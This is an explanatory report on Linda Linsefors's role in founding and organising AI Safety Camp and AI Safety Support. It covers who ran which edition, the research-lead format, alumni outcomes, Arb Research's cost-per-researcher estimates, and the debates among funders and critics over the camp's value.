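# Linda Linsefors's Influence on AI Safety Careers and Training Programs

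## What Linsefors built and which parts she ran

Linda Linsefors is a physicist by training who has worked since about 2017 on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. She has done some research, but much of her work has been field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and supporting them there. She started AI Safety Camp (AISC), a program first run in 2018 in which small teams, mostly of newcomers, carry out an AI safety project over weeks or months. Twenty-nine people have organised at least one of the camp's first ten editions, and most of those editions ran without her. In 2020 she and JJ Hepburn founded AI Safety Support (AISS), an organisation that gave early-career researchers coaching, events and resources.

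### The first camp

Linsefors earned her doctorate at Université Grenoble Alpes with work on loop quantum gravity. By early 2018 she had studied AI safety online for about a year while working at a laboratory in Umeå, Sweden. This biography comes from *AI Safety Research Camp*, AI Safety Camp's February 2018 proposal for its first camp. The problem the organisers wanted to solve was that very few experts had time to train newcomers. An online course called RAISE was still in development, and the proposal mentions internships at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as possible next steps after a camp. The organisers proposed an "on-ramp" for people who already accepted the arguments for AI safety and wanted to start doing research.

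According to AI Safety Camp's June 2018 account, Linsefors was looking for AI safety researchers to work with, and in November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to find a "multiplayer solution" that would help others too. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student, overheard her describing the plan and wanted to join. While couchsurfing, she met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, and the two set up a Facebook group through which Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the project. The core team formed within a week.

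The team planned a small trial in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp in July. Thirty-two people applied for the trial, too many for the twelve-person flat the organisers had booked, so they took over a whole hostel and ran the full version three months early. About twenty people came. They had prepared online for about six weeks in five teams, on topics they had proposed themselves, and then worked together in person for ten days without teachers. The camp cost €11,572. Linsefors also took part in the research. AI Safety Camp's list of project outputs includes her on a team with James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, whose paper *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* earned a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine learning conference.

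Ellen has since called himself "at best a co-founder" and credited Linsefors as the initiator. This fits the 2018 account, in which Linsefors had the idea and took the first steps, and a group of volunteers turned it into an event. Organising it left most of the volunteers exhausted and unwilling to lead another one soon. Some of the participants took over and organised AISC2 that October with the Czech effective altruism group.

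### Who organised which edition

AI Safety Camp keeps statistics on its editions, including who organised them and how many people joined.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Organisers | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Apr 2018 | Gran Canaria | Linsefors, Schoots, McGrath, Kristoffersson, Ellen, Wissemann | 20 |
| AISC2 | Oct 2018 | near Prague | Heidecke, Kulveit, Wissemann, Nadvorník, Nemcova, Cooper | 27 |
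| AISC3 | Apr–May 2019 | Madrid | Ellen, Kavanagh, Lindner, Steuer, Nemcova, Perry, Gavenčiak, Heidecke | 28 |
| AISC4 | May 2020 | online | Yoon, Goldowsky-Dill, Kosch, Hepburn, Player, Ellen, Bested | 24 |
| AISC5 | Jan–May 2021 | online | Ellen, Baron, Möhn, Chiswick, Goldowsky-Dill | 22 |
| AISC6 | Jan–Jun 2022 | online | Ellen, Uustalu, Shimi, Joseph | 45 |
| AISC7 | Oct 2022 | near Prague | Uustalu, Ellen | 11 |
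| AISC8 | Jan–Jun 2023 | online | Linsefors, Uustalu, Ellen | 65, plus 14 leads |
| AISC9 | Jan–Apr 2024 | online | Linsefors, Ellen | 122, plus 24 leads |
| AISC10 | Jan–Apr 2025 | online | Linsefors, Ellen, Kralisch | 156, plus 31 leads |

In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors (2025) names the same four editions as hers and says that Ellen co-organised every edition except AISC2. So by April 2024, he had organised eight of the nine camps and she had organised three. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who attended AISC6, also said that his edition ran without her. This matters for credit because some of the strongest alumni testimony comes from that edition.

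The camps Linsefors co-organised were mostly the big ones, so her share of participants is larger than her share of editions. Her camps account for about 363 of the 520 people who joined over ten editions, not counting leads (some people came more than once). But applications had already risen before she came back, from 39 for AISC5 to 229 for AISC6. They then stayed roughly level, at 219 for AISC8 and 240 for AISC9. Over those last three editions, the number of people joining rose from 45 to 65 to 122. The camp was taking in a much larger share of its applicants, probably because of the format it introduced at AISC8.

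### Workshops, unconferences and AI Safety Support

Between AISC1 and AISC8, Linsefors focused on shorter events. She announced two of them in Linsefors (2019), *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August*, both at a residence in Blackpool, England, for people working on effective altruist projects. One was a four-day workshop for beginners. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group where she had been an intern, paid for it. She taught an optional first day on machine learning. The participants then tried to solve AI safety, heard lectures on what others had tried, and tried again on the last day. The workshop filled up, and in Linsefors (2019), *Learning-by-doing AI Safety Research workshop*, she promised a second round, which took place in October. One participant in that round found that existing research agendas made more sense after trying to invent one.

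The other August event was the Technical AI Safety Unconference, or TAISU. An unconference starts with an empty schedule that participants fill with their own talks and discussions. TAISU admitted only people with some earlier involvement in the field. Attending the camp or the beginners' workshop was enough, so a complete newcomer could do the workshop one weekend and qualify for the unconference the next.

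From 2020 the events moved online. AI Safety Support lists an online version of TAISU in May 2020, a series of discussion days from June 2020 to March 2021, an online community weekend for the forum LessWrong in September 2020, and another unconference in April 2021. It also counts the 2019 events as its own, though they predate the organisation, because it says the same motivation produced them. The list doesn't name the organisers of individual events, so it is less clear than for Blackpool how much of the online series was Linsefors's own work. Hepburn, her co-founder at AISS, had also been involved in the camp, as one of the organisers of AISC4.

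### How the research-lead format works

At AISC1 to AISC5, the organisers first accepted participants, then had everyone brainstorm project ideas, then sorted people into teams by interest. Linsefors later called this "kind of a mess", because it was hard to coordinate and sometimes produced teams whose members only superficially wanted the same thing. At AISC6, mentors picked the topics instead. The AISC8 organisers also settled the topics first, but let anyone apply to propose one. The camp calls the person who proposes a project its research lead. The research lead also writes the project plan and works on the project with the team, but need not be an experienced mentor.

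The cycle begins in late summer with an open call. In August 2024, AI Safety Camp published the call for the 2025 edition under Linsefors's name, inviting anyone with a project idea and some research experience.

Applicants then write a plan using AI Safety Camp's template. They explain the project's theory of change, meaning how success would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and the assumptions about AI and society behind it. They also describe the first step, a backup plan, the most and least ambitious versions of the project, and what the team will have produced by the end. A separate section covers whether the project could make the world worse, for example by advancing AI capabilities. The lead also states the team size (normally three to five people, including the lead), the skills members need, and how many hours a week the lead will put in. Applicants can send in an unfinished plan,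 and the organisers will help with it.

The organisers talk to every applicant and decide which projects to accept. They admitted 24 of 40 would-be leads for AISC9 and 31 of 51 for AISC10. At AISC9 they divided the projects by subject. Ellen, who believes that no one can make artificial general intelligence safe, took those aimed at stopping or restricting AI development, and Linsefors took the rest, which was most of them. Each could accept a project without the other's agreement. Linsefors did not have to believe that a project would succeed, but the lead had to have actually thought about AI risk and be able to explain, from reasonable and consistent assumptions, why the plan might make a difference. The plan also had to be workable, and its possible harms could not be too large.

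In the autumn the camp publishes the accepted plans, and anyone can apply to join the projects they like. The leads choose their own teams from the applicants, and Linsefors has said she would never ask a lead to take someone they did not want. The teams work online and part-time for about three months, from January to April, and present their results at the end.

Handing selection to the leads relieved the organisers of a huge task, and Linsefors credits this and the simpler team formation for the camp's growth. AISC9 had a staff of two. Sources differ on its size. The organisers' fundraising appeal listed 130 participants in 26 projects. The camp's statistics show 122 team members and 24 leads joining, 146 people in all, with 108 team members apparently staying to the end. Linsefors (2024), in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, gives 159. The statistics match the appeal's count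 of 26 projects, since five of the initial 29 fell through and two split.

Linsefors likely played a large part in creating the format, which was introduced with AISC8, the edition for which she returned. The evidence doesn't support giving her sole credit, because she describes the format as something "we" did, and Ellen and Kristi Uustalu organised AISC8 with her.

### Her reasons for the design

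Linsefors ranks learning by doing first among the ways the camp is supposed to work. She thinks people can learn some things about research only by trying it, and that many who have read enough to start will not do so alone. She argues that a mentor speeds up learning but is not necessary, since the field could not have begun otherwise. She adds that senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than those in physics, her former field, so newcomers lose less by working without them.

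This is also her answer to people who compare the camp with MATS, a selective, largely in-person program that pairs promising researchers with established AI safety mentors. She recommends MATS to anyone who can get in, but argues that it cannot grow much because well-known mentors are scarce, and that hundreds of people worth supporting remain after it makes its selections. The camp accepts unknown project leads, who give their time in exchange for help with their projects. Because it is online and part-time, people who cannot leave a job or degree can take part. She is proud of its fairly high acceptance rate, which she put at 192 of 420 applicants for AISC10, and does not want to lower it for prestige. Every rejected lead receives personal feedback, and rejected team applicants can ask to be introduced to others who live near them.

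Linsefors describes her policy on research directions as "lets try everything". She thinks there is a significant chance that the solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is something no one has thought of yet, and that people find such things by following their own ideas rather than a curator's. This policy could lead newcomers to lose months to bad projects. She replies that participants are adults who decide for themselves, after the camp has told them what to expect and the project lead has published a plan detailed enough to judge. This may not protect them well, since the people reading the plans often have the least experience in telling a promising project from a poor one, and the camp's critics have strongly objected to the quality of its projects. Linsefors acknowledges that one AISC8 participant regretted joining.

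She also concedes that most participants no longer help invent the projects, which she considers a real loss, though she thinks the change was worth it. Three months of part-time work is not much, so she expects the lessons and connections to matter more than the results. She says contact between teams weakened when the camp went online, and the camp's feedback forms support this. Asked how likely they were to turn to someone outside their own team for help, participants gave an average of 3.28 at AISC4, 2.74 at AISC6 and 2.50 at both AISC8 and AISC9, while the average for teammates stayed near or above 4. The forms for the in-person camps did not include the question, so they cannot show how much contact was lost in the move itself.

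### The camp without her

In December 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that Linsefors would take a break from organising after AISC10 and stay on as an adviser. She said she gets restless running the same thing too many times and wanted to do other things. One of them was research. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects the mathematics of an earlier proposal about how one neural network can hold many smaller ones in compressed form.

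Robert Kralisch and Ellen took over. Ellen coordinated the projects on stopping or pausing AI, and Kralisch coordinated the conceptual and technical ones. AISC11 ran online from January to April 2026. In its call for that edition, AI Safety Camp renamed the research lead a "Project Lead" but otherwise kept the procedure, including letting leads choose their own teams. In March 2026 AI Safety Camp was raising money for AISC12, with Kralisch and Ellen as the contacts. They plan to check each project's research assumptions more rigorously at the application stage, which would be a stricter filter than Linsefors used.

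## Where camp alumni went and how much the camp changed

While raising money for AISC11, AI Safety Camp published a list of positions its alumni had since taken. The list includes 29 jobs, a contract with Anthropic, seven internships and four scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute. It also includes at least 16 founders of ten organisations, among them Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that hired four more alumni, and AI Standards Lab, which has worked on European AI standards. The list covers only the positions the organisers know about.

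They also count $1.4 million in grants to projects that began at the camp. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, January 2024) had put the total at about $600,000. Three of the 11 funded projects received more than 80% of the $1.4 million. An AISC8 team working on policy for high-risk AI got $594,000, an AISC7 project on whether artificial general intelligence is inherently unsafe got $305,000, and an AISC3 project on modelling cooperation got $240,000. Five of the others got $10,000 or less. The editions Linsefors co-organised account for nearly half the money, but almost all of that went to the AISC8 team.

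These records show where alumni went, but not whether the camp influenced their choice. Someone who was already about to take a safety job counts the same as someone who had never considered one. The list includes Linsefors and Hepburn as founders of AI Safety Support, though Linsefors was working on AI safety before the camp existed. It also includes some jobs that the organisers wish alumni had not taken. They consider positions at OpenAI "net negative" and are seriously concerned about those at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

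### What alumni say

Testimony is better evidence of the camp's effect, because people know what they had been planning to do. The strongest comes from Lucius Bushnaq, who attended AISC6. In comments on the camp's fundraisers, he wrote that it got him into the field, that he knew of no other formal program that could have replaced it, and that there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it. He also gave the camp €5,000. His team studied modularity, the way neural networks divide into separable parts. The project won a $125,000 grant and continued at Apollo, where he thought four of the six people on his interpretability team had attended a camp. He was still in the field in the summer of 2026, when he was posting interpretability research on the forum LessWrong. Goodfire, an interpretability company, listed a paper summary under his name that May, so he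 has probably moved there.

Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo who attended the same edition, said the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but did less for him than MATS. He still thought it was worth funding because he guessed it was about 50 times cheaper.

Jacques Thibodeau had just left his job when he joined AISC6. His mentors spent a lot of time at EleutherAI, a research group, so he started spending time there too. He also took an introductory course on AI safety alongside the camp. He then went to MATS and became a funded independent researcher. He says he got his start through the camp, but one could reasonably credit the course and MATS as well.

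Ariel Gil's work at AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. In January 2025, Gil guessed that without the camp, starting full-time work in the field would have taken at least a year longer, and the European standards then nearing completion would have been much weaker. Gavin Leech, who attended AISC1 and later co-founded Arb Research, said he mainly got a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and less uncertainty about whether to try. He thought perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed one, and that this effect is far stronger in person.

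All of these people stayed in the field, and some were writing to help the camp raise money. People who left the field have less reason to comment on a fundraiser. Not all of the testimony bears on Linsefors, either. She co-organised Leech's edition, and probably Gil's, since AI Standards Lab seems to have grown out of the AISC8 team on high-risk AI. But Bushnaq, Hobbhahn and Thibodeau attended an edition that ran without her.

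### Arb's assessment

The organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to estimate what the camp achieves. Arb's Holton and Yagudin started from a simple model in which a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well they fit their projects. Effort, productivity and fit all have a ceiling, and a short camp probably can't change them for long. The number of researchers has no such ceiling, so they judged the camp mainly by conversion, meaning how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

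Arb looked up 101 participants from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. All three editions had taken place online, and enough time had passed for people to publish. Arb found 21 participants (20.8%) who had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-on work from it. It then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed career.

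Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps, and 24 of 249 replied. Four of them (16.7%) said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research. Another eight said they were already headed in that direction and the camp nudged them along. If the camp converted none of the 225 people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Sam Holton, the lead evaluator, thought 7.9% was the most reasonable of these figures. He gave a 70% probability that the camp would convert 5% to 10% of participants if it continued as it was.

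He had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, so the number surprised him. Of the eight, he considered Fabien Roger, who was at Redwood Research in January 2024, typical and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, probably the most impactful. He thought the camp had played a smaller part for Michael Pokorny, who by then had left a software job at Google for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Pokorny's move shows how much the result depends on what counts as success, since Arb treats it as a successful safety career and the organisers regard jobs at OpenAI as harmful.

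The survey also has some evidence of smaller benefits. Fourteen of 20 people had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of them thought it was crucial to getting grants or safety jobs. The median respondent had interacted with five other participants since the camp.

### The cost of a new researcher

Arb calculated the cost per conversion by dividing the camp's budget by the expected number of conversions. It assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of either $60,000 or $300,000, the low and high ends of the range the organisers had proposed. The table applies the same calculation to each conversion rate above.

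| Conversion rate | Where it comes from | Cost each at $60,000 | Cost each at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | survey, assuming no other conversions | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | Arb's low estimate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | plausible career changes | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | Arb's high estimate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% | all first-time publishers | $2,900 | $14,000 |

Arb's figures therefore imply a range of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, but its summary gives $12,000 to $30,000. Arb paired the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one, and left out the other two combinations. This would make sense if spending more money doubled the conversion rate, but Arb gives no evidence that it does. In a later fundraiser, AI Safety Camp put $230,000 of a $300,000 budget towards stipends, which might help people finish their projects without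 making many more of them change career. If the budget doesn't affect conversion, a new researcher costs $6,000 to $12,000 at the cheap camp and $30,000 to $60,000 at the expensive one, so the summary's range covers only budgets in between.

Holton and Yagudin compared these costs with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had paid for several camp editions and spent about $53,000 a year on each person it was supporting to build up their skills. They found the camp's cost similar or lower, even if every such grant created a new researcher. At $60,000, the camp is cheaper at every rate in the table. At $300,000, it is cheaper only if it converts at least 5.7% of participants, which is near the bottom of Arb's range.

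Holton and Yagudin also tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher was slightly better than paying an existing one, which cost the LTFF about $80,000 a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS called this a false equivalence, because the field can't fund good researchers unless someone has trained them. He thought training and mentorship were scarcer than money. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that if the field is limited by money, producing more researchers will not advance it.

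In the comments, Holton tried another measure, years of research per dollar. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of work, $1 million buys 333 years. Joel Becker replied that the Center for AI Safety framework Holton was borrowing discounts future years by 20% a year and counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. Holton revised the figure to about 75 and added that a three-year delay before people enter the field would halve that, so changes in assumptions alone lowered the estimate by almost nine-tenths.

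### How far the estimate can be trusted

The biggest problem is that Arb had no control group. People who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety, and interviews with participants in early 2022 suggested that many had thought about alignment for one to three years before they came. Some of the 21 who published would surely have done so anyway, especially as the field was growing. Arb tried to account for this by removing people with earlier research experience, but people without it can still have been determined to get some. A better test would compare participants with rejected applicants. Most AISC6 applicants never joined, so there were many to look up. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the camp presumably accepted the more promising applicants.

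Eight is also such a small number that, even if Arb was right about all eight, chance alone would give a 70% range of roughly 6% to 11%. Holton's range of 5% to 10% is no wider, so it allows for almost no mistakes about who converted. It isn't entirely clear who was in the group, either, since the camp's own statistics show 91 people joining the three editions, ten fewer than Arb studied.

The survey has different weaknesses. People with strong feelings are more likely to reply, and Arb counts four pivotal cases in one place and five in another. One of these cases is Leech, a director of Arb, whom the report presents as a typical researcher produced by the camp. The 1.6% figure accounts cautiously for people who didn't reply, but it still depends on respondents' own judgment of what would have happened without the camp.

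Publication is a poor proxy for a safety career. A student may publish one machine learning paper after the camp and never work on safety, and someone who goes into policy or operations may never publish. One AISC6 participant was a 61-year-old novelist who joined a project to design a role-playing game about alignment, hoping to learn about the subject and write about it. A search for new researchers would miss any effect the camp had on him. Holton and Yagudin didn't try to assess the quality of anyone's research, because they thought it too difficult. They also assumed that more safety research is good and that the camp does no harm. If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, as the camp's critics argue, the number of new researchers is a poor measure of the camp's value.

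Jan Kulveit, who had helped organise AISC2, objected that the camp's editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to evaluate them together. Holton and Leech replied that the main estimate used only the three online editions, and Leech added that it probably doesn't generalise. But the cost calculation applies the conversion rate from those editions to a camp of 100 people, and none of them was nearly that big. The larger camps were also less selective. This could have lowered the conversion rate by admitting people less ready for research, or raised it by admitting people with no other way into the field.

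Linsefors co-organised none of the three editions that Arb tracked, so the 7.9% figure measures neither her work as an organiser nor the research-lead format. She gets some indirect credit for it because she started the program, but other people recruited and supported those participants.

Arb's independence was also a concern. Both of its directors, Leech and Misha Yagudin, were camp alumni with friends in the community, and Yagudin co-wrote the report. Arb disclosed this and said that Holton's investigation was independent, but that Linsefors, Ellen and both directors were invited to comment before publication. Ellen said Leech had deliberately stood back and appointed Holton because Holton had no connection to the camp.

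Linsefors replied to critics that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs, and hadn't tried to influence the result. She said the payment was a one-off, so Arb had no future contract to protect. One critic answered that evaluators tend to feel indebted to whoever pays them, even if they expect no more money. Ellen accepted that commissioned evaluators rarely dare to criticize a client and that readers should treat the report with some skepticism. The conflict of interest probably matters less for the raw counts than for the judgement calls, such as who had plausibly changed career and which cost range to put in the summary.

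### Conversion and acceleration

Arb's cost figures exclude acceleration, which means helping people who were headed for safety work anyway get there sooner or better prepared. Gil mostly describes this kind of help. Twice as many survey respondents reported a nudge as called the camp pivotal.

BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety and has a camp alumnus among its founders, tried to separate the two effects for its 2022 alignment course. Leech thought this course was a better comparison for the camp than MATS, since the course and the camp both tried to take most of the seriously interested people. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. It judged from the applications that 18 of those people were already working on AI safety, and by 2024 it counted 123 working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 85 had said when they applied that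 they wanted to work in the field, so BlueDot classed them as accelerated. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

BlueDot reports the 123 as 37% of the cohort, but 123 out of 342 is 36%, and 342 is the number of offers, not the number of people who took or finished the course. BlueDot didn't reliably track attendance that year. Using the same denominator, the 20 redirected people are 5.8%, near the bottom of Arb's range for the camp. At roughly £440 a student, that is about £7,500 per redirected person. The similarity is fairly weak evidence because BlueDot was assessing its own course and had no control group. One person can also appear in both programs' counts, as Thibodeau's path shows.

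Kidd argued that acceleration is the better way to judge MATS. In his view, producing a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and training often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. MATS mostly takes people who already understand AI safety, so much of its value comes from making them competent sooner. He described the field as a pipeline in which different programs move people from one stage to the next. He thought it was hard to divide credit for a researcher among programs, and recommended judging each by how well it moves people through its own stage. For both MATS and the camp, that meant turning people who understand the problem into people who can work on solutions and attract funding or get hired.

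Holton agreed with this funnel model and saw MATS as a next step after the camp for many participants. Linsefors disagreed, writing that funnel models are "not wrong exactly" but miss so much that they often do more harm than good. She said that the stories people tell when you talk to them are not that linear, and that the model makes the camp and MATS look like better and worse versions of the same thing. Camp participants are at many different stages, which she thinks helps the projects. One person who had led a project returned the next year as a member of someone else's team. She saw this as an experienced person lending their skills to a project that could use them, though it would look like a step backwards on a funnel diagram.

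Linsefors and Kidd agreed that the camp helped people develop as research leads, a benefit Arb had left out. Kidd said several MATS alumni credited the camp with this, and he thought the field was short of people who could plan and run projects. Linsefors said she had heard the same from several leads at the most recent camp and was very proud of it. This is the part of the camp's impact most closely tied to the format she helped introduce, but nobody has measured it.

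Her objection is a good reason not to rank the camp below MATS on a single scale. But funders still have to choose between the programs, so they need estimates of what each one changes. Linsefors accepted that it is hard to divide credit when someone has attended several programs. She wanted Arb to ask the alumni, and had specifically requested interviews with the most successful ones about how much the camp had mattered to them. She said the answers would appear in a second report. In May 2026, Holton's author page on LessWrong still showed only the first report, by Holton and Yagudin, so the second had probably not come out.

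## What funders and critics concluded about the camp

Among funders, Oliver Habryka's opinion has mattered most to the camp. He runs the organisation behind LessWrong and evaluated the camp for the LTFF. He recommended grants to it in 2019 and 2021 but recommended against funding the 2023 online edition, by which time he was judging the camp on different evidence.

### Habryka's judgements for the Long-Term Future Fund

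The May 2021 grant report from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, included Habryka's reasons for giving the camp $85,000 and his two earlier assessments. In April 2019 he had heard broadly good things from participants and liked the camp's emphasis on rigorous reasoning. He thought the camp was more useful because Europe offered few chances to work on alignment, but also riskier, because it could cause long-term problems for the community there if it became the main place for alignment and wasn't good enough. His main worry was personal conflict, which reviews of earlier camps suggested had affected many participants. He thought a more serious conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do real harm. He still considered the grant a good bet, because the camp cost little compared with the good it might do.

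When he recommended the next grant, he was less certain about the camp than about anything else he recommended in that round. He had seen little evidence about the last two camps and generally expected work of this kind to be poor. He thought it was a very good sign that every AISC2 participant had produced something, such as a write-up or code. But he could find no comments on any of it from alignment researchers, and he worried that newcomers were getting too little feedback and mentorship.

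Before the 2021 grant, he surveyed some past participants and talked to alumni who had since done promising work. As far as he could tell, mentorship had barely improved. But some alumni reported very substantial benefits and none reported substantial harm. Everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would have done instead. He had also come to think that newcomers needed more events like this, and few others existed. This is the best-informed judgement by any of the camp's funders, since he asked people about their alternatives. His judgement mostly concerns editions that other people organised, because Linsefors had organised only AISC1 by then.

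For the 2023 edition, Habryka evaluated the proposed research leads and their teams directly, because the new format relied on them more. Almost none of the leads or research directions excited him, and he thought the leads were markedly worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still felt good about the LTFF's earlier grants, but he didn't think the record of past camps, which Arb relied on, could predict how well later ones would do.

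Of the expert judgements, this one bears most directly on Linsefors's own work, because she returned for that edition and helped introduce its format. But it was a forecast based on the plans, so it cannot show what the participants learned. The organisers said that one evaluator had handled their applications to both the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another major funder, and had been too busy to look closely. Ellen's later reply to Habryka suggests that he was the evaluator, so the two refusals were not independent. The LTFF later gave $10,000 to a project from AISC9.

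### The 2024 funding crisis

The refusals came at a bad time. Some of the camp's money had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In June 2023 the organisers froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors tried to recover it. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and Ellen ran AISC9 as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from SFF, but could only spend it on participants' stipends.

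In early 2024, AI Safety Camp announced that there would be no tenth edition (AISC10) without funding. The organisers drew up two main budgets for it. The smaller, at $58,000, would pay two organisers for four months, with no stipends and no continuous support for teams once their projects had started. The larger, at $313,000, would pay three organisers for six months and provide $185,000 in stipends. Besides Bushnaq's €5,000, the organisers had $7,000 in offers from five donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and would lose those offers unless they raised another $21,000. Linsefors wrote that if they only just reached the minimum, she would try to run something like a camp and then probably quit.

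The camp raised enough for its low-budget version. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen listed $65,500 from Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 in early grants from SFF. SFF did not follow these with a main grant, explaining that it had been overwhelmed by about 100 projects and that funding had become tighter.

Some funders turned the camp down for reasons other than its quality. Asked about Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in AI safety, Ellen said its programs favoured university courses and selective schemes for highly talented young people, and the camp was neither. The camp's one application, a brief request to replace the frozen FTX money, had failed. He admitted that his public attacks on Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies probably hadn't helped. He and Linsefors were also unwilling to choose research topics to please a funder.

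### The case against the camp

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thought there was more than a 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to fund the camp. He asked whether anyone had written a case against it, then made one himself.

He argued that the camp probably wasn't getting the best people, because MATS had overtaken it in prestige and strong applicants could also join the Astra fellowship or go straight to residencies at AI companies. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average but said this was deliberate, since the camp is meant to take people whom selective programs miss. Some participants get into MATS later, which she took as proof that the camp supports people MATS doesn't yet recognise, though some of them might have got in without the camp. Another commenter defended the camp on the grounds that MATS asks applicants about previous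 research experience and newcomers need somewhere to get it.

Kwa also doubted that the camp made good use of mentors' time. Linsefors replied that it wasn't drawing on the same scarce mentors, then raised the harder question of how inexperienced leads and participants could do well together. She argued that planning and leading one project is much easier than providing general mentorship. She also thought that requiring leads to work alongside their teams largely makes up for their inexperience, though it takes more of their time. This partly answers Habryka's old complaint about mentorship, since participants get regular attention from someone who cares about the project. But even a hard-working team may still need an expert to tell it that it is working on the wrong question.

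The AISC8 participant who regretted joining said they could have learned more by spending the time on other things. Linsefors said she took this seriously but regularly met alumni who had found the camp useful. She is more likely to meet people who stayed in the field, so these encounters probably make regret look rarer than it is.

Chris Leong, who joined the 2020 camp and later returned to lead a project, valued both experiences but wanted stricter selection of projects. He thought the camp expected too much of newcomers by leaving them to judge the projects, and that they would learn how to think about impact by working on projects with a strong case for it. Linsefors replied that the camp already checked every project's theory of change. However, the organisers had listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the most likely causes of failure. As volunteers, they had settled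 for a quicker check at AISC9, rejecting a third of the proposals for restricting AI and a fifth of the others.

Kwa also objected that only two papers on the camp's list dated from after 2021, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Bushnaq pointed out that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Bushnaq also argued that if the early camps were good, as Kwa had heard from colleagues, papers were a poor measure of quality. Linsefors said that the list covered only work done at the camp, while most of the benefit came from skills people used afterwards. She gave Hobbhahn's later publications as an example. Ellen added that the organisers had never pushed teams to publish in prestigious places, and that past camps had produced about 50 research outputs, counting forum posts.

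Kwa looked at one of those posts, on ways to stop an AI from optimizing too hard for a goal. He thought it was slightly weaker than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks, and he estimated that the camp's team had spent 24. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15, with each person working about ten hours a week, and said they were beginners who had spent much of that time learning. By either estimate the team was slower than Kwa, as one would expect of a training program. One post is weak evidence about the average, and neither side in the debate reviewed a larger sample.

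Kwa's objection to counting new researchers was harder to answer. He argued that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so an evaluator should estimate the total value of what recent alumni go on to do. He didn't have time to make that estimate himself. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and said that a lack of very successful alumni would have been "a major strike" against the camp. The camp had some, but she was less sure how many would have succeeded without it. Kwa's objection favours selective programs only if selectors can spot the best future researchers early, in which case MATS will already have most of them. Otherwise, a cheap program that admits many people has a better chance of including them.

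A year later, a commenter on the AI Safety Camp appeal for AISC11 passed on another complaint, that the camp's scope was "way too broad". The commenter suggested letting donors pay for technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse. Ellen replied that the organisers spent more than half their time on communications and logistics for everyone, that earmarked stipends would be burdensome to administer, and that separate fundraising could cause conflict within the camp. Yet the organisers had offered in the AISC10 appeal to earmark donations for whatever the donor wanted. Breadth makes fundraising harder, since a donor who likes a fifth of the projects has to pay for the rest as well.

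The replies persuaded some people. Kwa called Bushnaq's account of the camp "pretty reassuring". Another reader had at first found Kwa's criticisms helpful, but decided that the comparison with MATS wasn't very useful and that a shortage of papers was unsurprising in an introductory program.

### The dispute over projects to stop AI development

Kwa had also questioned Ellen's judgement, citing posts Ellen had written or shared arguing that no one could control artificial general intelligence. The reader who changed their mind thought this mattered less because Linsefors was responsible for most of the projects. Ellen's stream had about five projects in each of the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the rest of the camp had about five times as many.

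Linsefors did not share Ellen's view that alignment is impossible. She wasn't sure, but she thought it was probably technically possible and that researchers needed more time to solve it. She therefore supported both technical research and efforts to slow AI down. She suggested listing the stop and pause projects first on the camp's website to give them more attention. Because she supported Ellen's stream, a donor who objected to its aims was also disagreeing with her.

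Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to the AISC11 appeal but hesitated to give more, partly because he thought campaigns to stop AI were polarizing and partly because he might prefer to get advanced AI sooner. Habryka considered "stop AI" a reasonable position, but he didn't trust Ellen's reasoning, and he said this was the main reason he wasn't supporting the camp. Otherwise, he would have considered filling the funding gap himself.

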